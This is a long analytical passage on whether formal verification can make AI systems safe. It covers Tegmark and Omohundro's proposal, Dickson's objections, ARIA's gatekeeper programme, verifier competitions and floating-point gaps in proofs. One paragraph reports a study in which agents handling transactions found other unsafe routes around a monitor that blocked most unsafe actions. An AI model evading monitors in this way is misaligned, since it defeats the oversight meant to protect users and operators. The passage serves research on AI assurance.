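In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an earlier and bolder proposal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.) Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computer hardware that provably works only in one place or for a limited time.

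Formal verification appeals to assessors because an untrusted AI system could supply a design and a proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design. Assessors would still have to trust the world model and the specification, which are the focus of Dickson's essay.

### A proof about the world is a proof about a model

Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about a physical system depends on how well the symbols describe it. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, so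 eliminating the software risk would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical behaviour will cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. Omohundro disagrees, partly because physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events. This reply is weaker than it looks, because engineers rarely derive the behaviour of a bridge or a chip from particle physics. They use approximations fitted to measurements and add safety margins to allow for their errors.

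Omohundro has a better reply to the point about short periods, which is that simulating a system step by step is only one way to prove things about it. The example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If x is the distance from the middle, m the mass and k the stiffness of the spring, then

m d²x/dt² = −kx

A simulation of this equation covers a limited time and accumulates errors. But consider the energy:

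E = ½m(dx/dt)² + ½kx²

The energy's rate of change is dx/dt multiplied by (m d²x/dt² + kx), and the equation of motion makes the bracket zero. The energy E therefore stays constant, and because neither of its terms can be negative, |x| can never exceed √(2E/k). If k = 2 and the weight starts from rest at x = 1, then E = 1 and the weight stays between −1 and 1 forever.

The same idea works on more complicated systems. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that never increases as a system evolves. Writing one by hand for a power grid with a neural controller may be infeasible. Ammann expects engineers could train a neural network to serve as one, and that checking it would take far less work than finding it.

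These methods account for time, but they still rely on an equation that only approximates the physical system. The bound on x holds for any spring that obeys the equation. If a person pushes the weight, they add energy that the equation doesn't include, so the bound may no longer hold.

### Harms that are hard to model

Dickson also doubts that anyone could build a world model for the threats that worry people most. Proving a DNA sequence harmless would require a model that predicts what the sequence does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can last for years.

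A model would also need data on its starting conditions. In 2024, Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson notes that people still had to correct the map by hand.

The objection is strong against a proof that a sequence is harmless, but Tegmark and Omohundro's example was narrower. Suppose a synthesiser compares every order s with a list L of dangerous stretches of DNA. The specification could be:

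the machine makes s ⇒ no stretch of s appears in L

This is a property of a program that compares text, and proving it requires no simulation of a body. Omohundro argues more generally that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, rather than try to verify whatever they have built. However, the proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from L. Biologists have to keep the list up to date, and no verifier can detect what they have left out.

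Misinformation is hard to specify formally, even in a narrow form. A true statement can mislead when quoted out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will post a reply online or delete it. The developer could prove that the chatbot never outputs certain sentences, but few people would accept that as proof that it does not mislead.

### Which system the proof describes

Advocates of guaranteed safety say that anyone could check their proofs with little need for trust. Dickson replies that a buyer could check every step of a proof about a DNA synthesiser without knowing whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof. The wiring might differ, or somebody might have added a back door. Dickson therefore expects such proofs to need intensive and continuous physical inspection. Online services seem even harder to verify, because a user cannot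 see what is at the other end of the connection.

Cryptographers have since made progress on the online case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves that a specific language model generated a specific reply. The operator first commits to the model's weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each reply then comes with a proof. For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

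FlashProve still needed about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as ordinary serving software running the same model. Its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a proof assistant, but do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. Help Net Security notes that someone has to check the Lean statements by hand. FlashProve's proofs identify the model a customer is using but do not show that it is safe. They could connect a separate safety proof to that model, if one existed.

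### AI-written proofs and the cost of specifications

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help people find proofs, but expected it to help much less with modelling and specification, which human experts had already worked on for decades. Dickson thought that only a superintelligence might provide major help with significant AI threats, and that by the time one existed it would be too late.

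Finding proofs has become much quicker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks, generating about six billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million, those tokens would cost $150,000. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, the mathematical consultant John Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page paper from OpenAI, which OpenAI verified in Lean in 17 hours. Cook describes this as a cost reduction of four orders of magnitude, but his estimate of human effort is a guess, and he compares people's working hours with a computer's running time.

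Proof checking has kept up with the long proofs that AI can help produce. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations from the Lean community certified it within about a day, using several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

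Nobody could have read 17 million lines in that time. People had to check that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have known how to state since 1859. Safety engineers seldom start with such a precise statement of what they need to prove.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on controlling AI agents, which are language models that carry out sequences of actions. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Such translations are usually valid formal text even when they are wrong, so a verifier can process them without an error message and prove a plan safe against a requirement that nobody intended.

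Specifying each action correctly may also not be enough. The review defines the safe success rate as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without ever violating the safety property. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, since each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain. The figures may well change, but so far they fit Dickson's expectation that specification would improve more slowly than proof.

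### Conventional software

Ordinary programs are a better target, partly because some useful specifications are almost the same for all of them. Nearly every program should avoid crashing or writing outside its own memory. In October 2026, Anthropic announced work with Theorem, a program verification company, that made use of such shared specifications. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") summarises the results.

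Claude started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. It converted them into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it could also repair the code and prove the new version.

The proofs apply to compiled code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler. An assessor still has to trust Rocq, the formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and the specifications. The results cover only single-threaded programs that include all their libraries in one file and run in a modelled Linux environment. Anthropic stresses that each guarantee extends only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

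The work found hundreds of bugs that ordinary tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that random testing would rarely reach. Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to considerably reduce the cost of checking critical components, although this is a forecast, not a measured saving.

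Freedom from crashes is a modest property, since a decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. Proving that a program does its job requires a specification of that job, and projects with this aim tend to be smaller. *High Voltage*, from the formal methods company Galois, announces an AI-assisted attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up encrypted WireGuard connections. The project aims to prove that the code is memory safe and follows the protocol's specification. Galois describes it as a stress test on a timescale that manual proof could not meet.

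There is good evidence that software verified in this way can withstand attack. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks on systems that included a crewed helicopter. The obstacle, according to Ammann, is that proof effort has grown steeply with the size of the system, though AI-written proofs might change this.

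### Learned weights

Proofs about code now take less work, but this has not made large models much easier to verify. Programmers divide a program into functions with known purposes, so a prover can check them one at a time, whereas training does not divide a network's weights this way. If a verifier split 100 units into two cases each, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations to check. Good tools avoid most of them, but the networks in VNN-COMP are still far smaller than the 400-billion-parameter model used to test FlashProve.

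Researchers have tried to shorten such proofs by first working out how a network computes its answers. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by a supporter of formal methods, describes the results of one such project, Compact Proofs, as unimpressive. On a toy problem with toy transformers (the type of network behind language models), the computation required for the proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would multiply the computation by nearly eight. The essay calls applying formal methods to the learned component "a nonstarter".

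That is one person's judgement, and it is too sweeping for small networks. Engineers proved useful properties of the learned bearing-life estimator in ForMuLA. But a faster verifier would not be enough for language models. Local robustness makes sense when nearby inputs should get the same answer, but adding the word "not" to a prompt changes very little of the text and may make the opposite reply correct.

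Many supporters of formal methods have turned to the software around the model instead. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND, an American research institute, published a paper in June 2026 on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the idea to facilities meant to protect trained models from the most capable states. It proposes formally verified protocols for communication between separate parts of the system, and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. These defences might make a model harder to steal, but they would not stop it from giving dangerous advice to an authorised user.

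The newsletter "Progress in GSAI" (guaranteed safe AI) dropped that name in late 2025. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), by the newsletter's author, explains that "guarantee" does not suggest the Swiss cheese model, in which safety engineers combine several imperfect layers whose holes do not line up. On this view, a verified module is one good layer in a system that still needs other safeguards.

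### Safeguarded AI's change of direction

The British programme has moved the same way. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, published its original Safeguarded AI thesis in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also sought to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a workflow that verifies what the AI proposes before anyone acts on it.

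Ammann, the programme's director, explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine learning strand and moved its £18 million to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. As of May 2026, the tooling work was fully funded, some money for applications was still unallocated, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.

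ARIA still hopes to reach energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems, so its new plan is not a concession to Dickson. But it has started with problems where engineers can describe both the system and its environment as software. The plan also treats two of Dickson's objections as open research problems: how people can audit specifications and assumptions once AI writes most of the proofs, and how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it describes the system in question.

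### Where a mandate would fit

A framework that requires formal verification should therefore specify which claims the requirement covers. The examples below differ mainly in whether engineers can state the property and model what it depends on.

| Claim | Can engineers state it exactly? | Can current methods prove it? | Does a mandate fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file-reading library never writes outside its memory | Yes | Yes, for many libraries | Yes |
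| The steering network's output never exceeds 1.5 | Yes, once they fix the input range | Yes, for small networks | Yes |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses every listed sequence | Yes | Yes, if its software is simple enough | Yes, with a separate duty to maintain the list |
| A chatbot never misleads its users | No | No | No |

For the first three rows, mandating a family of methods would give the assessor stronger evidence than tests alone, and the cost is falling for the two rows that concern conventional code. The mandate would not need to name a tool, because proof assistants and certificate checkers can confirm results from many sources.

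Mandating formal verification for the chatbot could do harm. A developer required to submit a proof would look for a property that was easy to prove, such as never printing a word from a fixed list, and the proof might then be given too much weight in the assurance case. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, accepts verification as an important part of a portfolio but warns against claiming too much for it. One reason is that a system's role can change easily. A few lines of code that repeatedly prompt a model for the next action and carry it out turn an advisory tool into an agent. A proof about the advisory tool would not cover the agent's actions.

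A general-purpose model may still contain or depend on components for which a formal verification mandate is suitable. A developer would know what to prove, and an assessor what to check, if the rule were "The software that controls access to the model's weights must have a machine-checked proof of memory safety". If the rule were only "The model must be formally verified", both would have to guess which property the regulator meant.

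## Whether different tools give the same answer

Different verifiers can give different results even when a framework states exactly which property the developer must prove. At VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on the 3,373 problems in the main track. One unfinished tool, Agate, produced invalid counterexamples because of a bug. The other 12 gave 24,126 answers that the organisers counted as correct and 180 that they counted as incorrect, an error rate below 1%. But in about 40% of cases a tool gave no answer, sometimes because its team had not entered it for those problems. When two verifiers differ, usually one has found a proof or a counterexample and the other has given no answer.

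### How the leading verifiers search

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. In the small steering network, splitting the input range at x = 0 was enough. An image has thousands of inputs, so α,β-CROWN can instead split on whether a hidden unit outputs zero. It uses each of these conditions to tighten its bounds, and works on many cases at once on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it can also use an exact optimiser.

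CORA and PyRAT compute a set that contains every output the network can reach. They often describe this set as a zonotope, which is a centre point plus several independent variations, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. For the steering network, a zonotope tool could write

x = e₁

h1 = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

h2 = 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃

where e₂ and e₃ cover the gap between each ReLU and a straight line. When the tool adds h1 and h2, e₁ cancels, which leaves y = 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the tool has proved the limit of 1.5 without splitting anything.

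Two other reachability tools, nnenum and NNV, use star sets. Each star set includes linear constraints that let it describe a single case exactly. In the steering network, one star set would represent y = −x for x from −1 to 0, and another y = x for x from 0 to 1. The number of sets can double at each hidden unit, so both tools start with estimates that take less computation.

NeuralSAT uses the search method of SMT solvers, which look for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. To prove the steering limit, it would look for a case in which y exceeds 1.5. Suppose it first assumes that h1 is active, meaning that its input is positive. Then h2 is zero and y equals x, which cannot exceed 1, so the assumption leads to a conflict. The solver records that h1 cannot be active and checks the other case, where y equals −x and again cannot exceed 1. No cases remain, so the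 property holds. On a large network, one recorded conflict can rule out many later combinations.

These families overlap. NeuralSAT also computes bounds to discard impossible cases, and a new tool, Vibecheck, combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and an optimiser.

Many tools also look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input to bring the output closer to a violation. SobolBox relies only on this kind of search. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones, and reports "verified" if the largest and smallest outputs it found are acceptable. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the output could be unacceptable in a narrow region the search missed.

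### Why sound tools return different results

Tools can give different results because some run out of time. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is a standard test, and the competition allows about two minutes for each of its properties. On one true property in 2026, PyRAT needed 2.1 seconds, NeuralSAT 14, nnenum 39, NNV 65 and ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, 99. With a one-minute limit, NNV and ACT would have returned no answer, although both can prove the property. Other ACAS Xu properties originally took days to verify, so a developer who can wait may get more agreement between tools than the competition suggests.

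Tools also differ in which networks they can analyse. Bright, from the University of Kent, supports only two common kinds of layer, with ReLU units. SobolBox returns "unknown" for networks with more than 21,201 varying inputs.

A tool can be good at proving properties but bad at refuting them. In 2026, the problems based on Collins Aerospace's bearing-life estimator included 45 true properties and 17 false ones. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found no violations. SobolBox found all 17 violations but verified only one property. An engineer who ran only one of these tools would leave many properties undecided, while running both would settle every one.

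### The 2025 competition

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, each a set of related problems. Kaulen and colleagues ran the tools on machines of equal cost, and teams had to fix their tools' parameters before seeing the final test problems.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect one, and scored nothing for "unknown". The organisers then scaled the points so the best tool on each benchmark received 100, and added up the scaled scores across benchmarks. The table gives the results under two rules for checking counterexamples. The "exact" rule required the network's recomputed output to violate the property, while the "tolerant" rule also accepted an output that fell short of a violation by up to 0.000001.

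| Tool | Correct answers (exact) | Incorrect (exact) | Incorrect (tolerant) | Score (exact) | Score (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
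| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The scores are a poor guide to how many problems a tool can solve. Under the exact rule, NNV ranked above nnenum despite giving 495 fewer correct answers, partly because every benchmark counts equally and NNV entered 15 while nnenum entered 11.

The penalty is also too small for safety evidence. If a tool guesses "verified" and is right with probability p, its expected score is

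10p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p exceeds 93.75%. A tool whose proofs were wrong 5% of the time would gain two points on average from each one. It would gain more in practice, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and penalise a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. No assessor should accept one false proof in twenty.

### How a tolerance of one millionth changed the results

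The organisers tried the tolerant rule because some counterexamples failed to replay on other hardware. When they accept a counterexample under this rule, every tool that had claimed a proof of the same property is marked wrong and loses 160 points, the 10 it had earned plus a 150-point penalty.

Each tool was credited with the same number of violations under both rules, but 433 proofs went from correct to incorrect: 382 from SobolBox, 19 from NNV, 18 from CORA, 12 from NeuralSAT and 2 from PyRAT.

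NNV's losses probably all came from one benchmark of 200 image classification problems. Under the exact rule, NNV received credit for 190 proofs there and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so the organisers must have credited both tools on at least 19 problems where their results contradicted each other. If those 19 proofs count as errors, NNV's total for the benchmark falls from 1,900 points to −1,140, which the organisers treat as zero. Its overall score did drop by 99.1, almost exactly the value of one benchmark, and nnenum moved ahead of it. NNV's probabilistic method may explain why it reported so many proofs.

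The same arithmetic shows a bigger conflict in a benchmark of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences. α,β-CROWN settled every problem, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. SobolBox was credited with 795 proofs, so at least 362 of them contradicted a counterexample credited to α,β-CROWN. Exact checking had counted only 21 errors against SobolBox on this benchmark.

The tolerant rule can also lead the organisers to reject a correct proof. Suppose the steering network's limit were y ≤ 1, which is true because the output never exceeds 1. One tool proves the limit, and another submits x = 1, where y is exactly 1, as a counterexample. With a tolerance of one millionth, the organisers would accept the counterexample and mark the proof as wrong. Some of the 433 reclassified proofs may therefore be correct, although the rule did expose many doubtful ones.

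A framework that compared verifiers by their error counts would need to specify how to check counterexamples, because SobolBox's count for the same runs can be 55 or 437 depending on the method.

### The revised rule in 2026

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues separated the question of whether a tool earns points for its counterexample from whether the counterexample refutes another tool's proof. The earlier rules had combined the two. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted range. If the recomputed output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns points and refutes any proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but no other tool loses any.

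This protects correct proofs, but two tools can both get credit for contradictory answers. That seems to have happened on a 50-problem benchmark on adaptive cruise control. The organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property must count as both proved and violated. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results for cases very close to a limit can still change with the numerical details of the run. An assessor could avoid most such cases by asking the developer to prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.49 for a steering correction that must stay below 1.5.

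The rule change may also explain why NeuralSAT did much worse in 2026. Some of its counterexamples may have had inputs slightly outside the permitted range, which the rules no longer allow. Its team listed the same version of the code in both years, but its errors on the sentence benchmark rose from none in 2025 to 86 in 2026, and it fell from second place overall to fourth. The organisers drew a new sample of problems, but that seems unlikely to account for so many errors. NeuralSAT also did slightly worse on ACAS Xu, where the 186 properties are the same every year. It solved all of them in 2025 and 183 in 2026.

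### Hidden counterexamples

The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench to expose false proofs that a comparison between tools would miss. It uses artificial problems whose counterexamples are hard to find by ordinary methods such as projected gradient descent. In the 2025 version, every problem had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably came from a bug. The 2026 version has 60 problems. Five tools each proved 14 of them, and no counterexample to those 14 was accepted, so some of the properties appear to be true.

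| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The test, which α,β-CROWN's own team designed, exposed eight errors in NeuralSAT and one in α,β-CROWN. The organisers count both faulty counterexamples and false proofs as incorrect results, so these nine errors may not all be dangerous. CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples but made no errors, which is how a sound tool should behave when its search fails.

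SoundnessBench had much less effect on the scores in 2025. Of the 62 errors counted under the exact rule, 61 came from other benchmarks. The organisers plan to explore using the known answers for scoring but do not yet do so, so a false proof on SoundnessBench is penalised only if a rival finds the counterexample.

Another benchmark with known answers, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into 100 small networks, half of which have a counterexample. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 correctly. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, made 14 errors even though it uses the same library for computing bounds, so a reliable library doesn't guarantee that a tool built on it will be reliable.

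The value of problems with known answers is clearest when one tool reports far more proofs than the others. On a 2026 benchmark of 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT reported a proof for every problem, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have a better method for these networks, and its developers have built in a check that compares its bounds with actual runs of the network. But the benchmark's designers had removed almost all problems with findable counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also made ten errors elsewhere in the competition. An assessor who received a proof that only ACT could produce would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

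### Whether the best tools complement each other

In the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other could not. This is a strong argument against prescribing only one tool, because some true properties would be impossible to prove with it.

More recent results support this argument less well. In 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 under the tolerant rule, so it was best or joint best on all 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026, it solved 94% of the regular problems and Vibecheck solved 92%, so neither could have solved many problems that the other missed. The clearest exceptions were ACT's unconfirmed proofs and a few violations, such as one that Vibecheck found in an image benchmark and α,β-CROWN missed.

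The tools further down the ranking also have different strengths. In 2026, n2v came fourth for counterexamples, with 1,045, but tenth for proofs, with 632. Although nnenum finished eleventh, it matched the winner on two benchmarks, one on bearing life and one on aircraft taxiing, by solving every problem. A developer with a small network of that kind might reasonably prefer nnenum, since it needs neither a graphics processor nor a commercial licence.

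α,β-CROWN placed first in 2022, 2025 and 2026, but the places below it change quickly. Vibecheck, which did not exist in 2025, came second in 2026 with 3,108 correct answers and no errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A framework that listed the best verifiers of 2025 would have excluded Vibecheck, while one that accepted any tool would have let developers rely on an AI-written program with almost no history of use.

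New versions of a tool can also lose abilities. CORA found all 23 violations on the bearing-life benchmark in 2025 but none of the 17 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the change. The drop is a good reason for a framework that approves a tool to test each new version before approving it too.

### One named tool, two tools or free choice

If a framework had to name a single verifier, α,β-CROWN would be the obvious choice, and developers would lose few proofs on networks like those in the competition. They could lose more on unusual industrial networks, which may be missing from the competition because teams propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track. A tool's own output also doesn't show when it is wrong. α,β-CROWN made only one error on SoundnessBench, but that error would have been hard to spot without known answers or another tool.

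Naming the technique would achieve much less. A rule that required only linear bound propagation would accept both SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, which even share a library. But in 2026, SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the regular problems and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. SuperSimple leaves out the branching that makes α,β-CROWN so powerful.

Requiring two tools to prove the same property reduces the risk of a false proof, but it also excludes any property that only one of them can prove. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and NeuralSAT proved 1,639. A rule that required proofs from both would have rejected at least 343 of α,β-CROWN's proofs, most of which are probably correct. With Vibecheck as the second tool, it would have rejected at least 35. Developers would need to know which pairs the framework accepts, so whoever writes the rule would also have to judge particular tools.

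The two tools must also be independent. Suppose each has a 1% chance of wrongly verifying a certain false property. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 0.01% of the time. If half of each tool's errors come from a shared library, both will be wrong at least 0.5% of the time. Independence is hard to judge from the tools' names alone. Bright uses published techniques from the α,β-CROWN family, n2v is a rewrite of NNV by the same university, and the Vibecheck team also works on nnenum.

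Differences in results are less of a problem for free choice of tools than they might seem, because one tool's "unknown" does not weaken another's proof, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. It is harder when only one tool can find a proof, especially if that tool produces no certificate for an independent checker to verify.

For such cases, a framework could require one proof and a serious attempt by a different team's tool to refute it. This would take developers less work than a second proof, and it would not exclude properties that only one verifier can handle. The framework would have to define a serious attempt, because tools vary widely in how well they search. On SoundnessBench in 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 hidden counterexamples, n2v found 14 and PyRAT found 7. A framework could set a minimum score on such a test and let developers use any search tool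 that reaches it, as long as the organisers replace the problems often enough that nobody can tune a tool to them.

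## Whether a proof still holds on the deployed system

Most verifiers prove a property of a mathematical function whose inputs, weights and outputs are real numbers. A vehicle runs a program that approximates this function with numbers of limited precision. The program could therefore violate the property even if every verifier proved that the function satisfies it.

### How a chip's arithmetic differs from the mathematics

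Deployed networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision (32 bits) has 24 significant digits, and double precision (64 bits) has 53. Single precision can therefore represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above that.

The exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1. Single precision gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers and the usual rule rounds it down to 2^24. Double precision can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly, so it gives 1, but it fails in the same way at 2^53.

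The order of the additions matters too. A single-precision program that computes 2^24 − 2^24 first and then adds 1 gets the right answer. Each hidden unit in a network adds up many products, and the order can depend on the software library, the processor and how the program divides the work between parallel threads. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, counting a + b and b + a as the same.

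Tiny rounding errors can make a true property false. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

The SoftSign function never decreases over the real numbers as its input increases. In single precision, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof over the real numbers that the output never decreases would be correct, but it would not hold for the single-precision program. The bearing-life estimator in ForMuLA had to satisfy a monotonicity property of this kind.

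### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-number function, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers round their bounds outwards to stay theoretically sound, but this does not make them practically sound.

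Suppose a verifier uses single-precision interval arithmetic to evaluate 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 from left to right. Every step is exact, so the verifier returns the range [1, 1], which is correct for the real-number sum. If the deployed program adds the 1 before subtracting, it outputs 0, which is outside that range.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the same order of operations as the program, with the same precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the guarantee does not hold in general. A verifier could use whichever order gives the most extreme result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. They also show that simple shortcuts, such as adding numbers from largest to smallest, can miss the lowest possible result.

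To test existing verifiers, they built five networks from one classifier of handwritten digits, each designed so that its behaviour depends on how the computer does the arithmetic. Two were sensitive to precision, because a sum like the one above is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. One of these classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, while the other did the reverse.

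The other three networks were sensitive to the order of additions. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments, using two machine learning libraries (PyTorch and Flux), CPUs and GPUs, and batches of 1 or 10 images. The table gives the accuracy of the network that failed most often.

| Images per batch | PyTorch, ordinary processor | PyTorch, graphics processor | Flux, ordinary processor | Flux, graphics processor |
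|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The weights and test images were the same in all eight runs. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 turned a useless classifier into an accurate one. The second network failed in only one environment, and the third failed in none.

They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images, including three configurations of β-CROWN, part of the winning tool at VNN-COMP. All ten detected the fault in the network from the table, but six missed the fault in the second of the order-sensitive networks. All ten missed the faults in the third and in a precision-sensitive network that failed at a precision the verifier was not using.

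Szász and colleagues argue that a practically sound verifier has to allow for every order of operations a complex system might use, because nobody can reliably list them all. On that view, the verifiers should have caught even the fault that never appeared in the eight environments. Their failure on precision is even harder to excuse, because single and double precision are both in common use. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two of the methods that missed these faults, are advertised as sound under floating-point arithmetic, but an assessor still has to ask whether that refers to the verifier's arithmetic or the vehicle's.

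### How far ordinary networks are affected

Networks built to deceive verifiers are weak evidence about networks that developers train in good faith. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested networks they had trained with a standard method for improving robustness. They darkened natural images until the verifier could only just prove robustness around them. They then searched around them and found images that the running program classified differently from the darkened ones, even though the verifier had ruled this out.

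False proofs can therefore occur on ordinary networks, but these images were chosen to lie extremely close to the point where the proof would fail. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) investigated whether the problem also affects the images and distances that users care about. The study tested a formally verified robustness checker that calculates in exact arithmetic, but assumes the network does too.

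For three ordinary image classifiers running in single precision, Murray found counterexamples only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The checker's usual distances for these classifiers range from 0.141 to 0.3. A search at those distances around the certified test images found no counterexamples, though it could have missed some. Lower precision makes the problem worse. In half precision (16 bits), the counterexamples were at distances between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

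Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger, while barely changing the real-number function. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At the usual distance, 24 of these certificates were false. For similarly altered classifiers, 204 certificates (2.5% of those issued) were false for clothing images and 370 (7.9%) for small colour photographs. These are minimum figures, because the search was not exhaustive.

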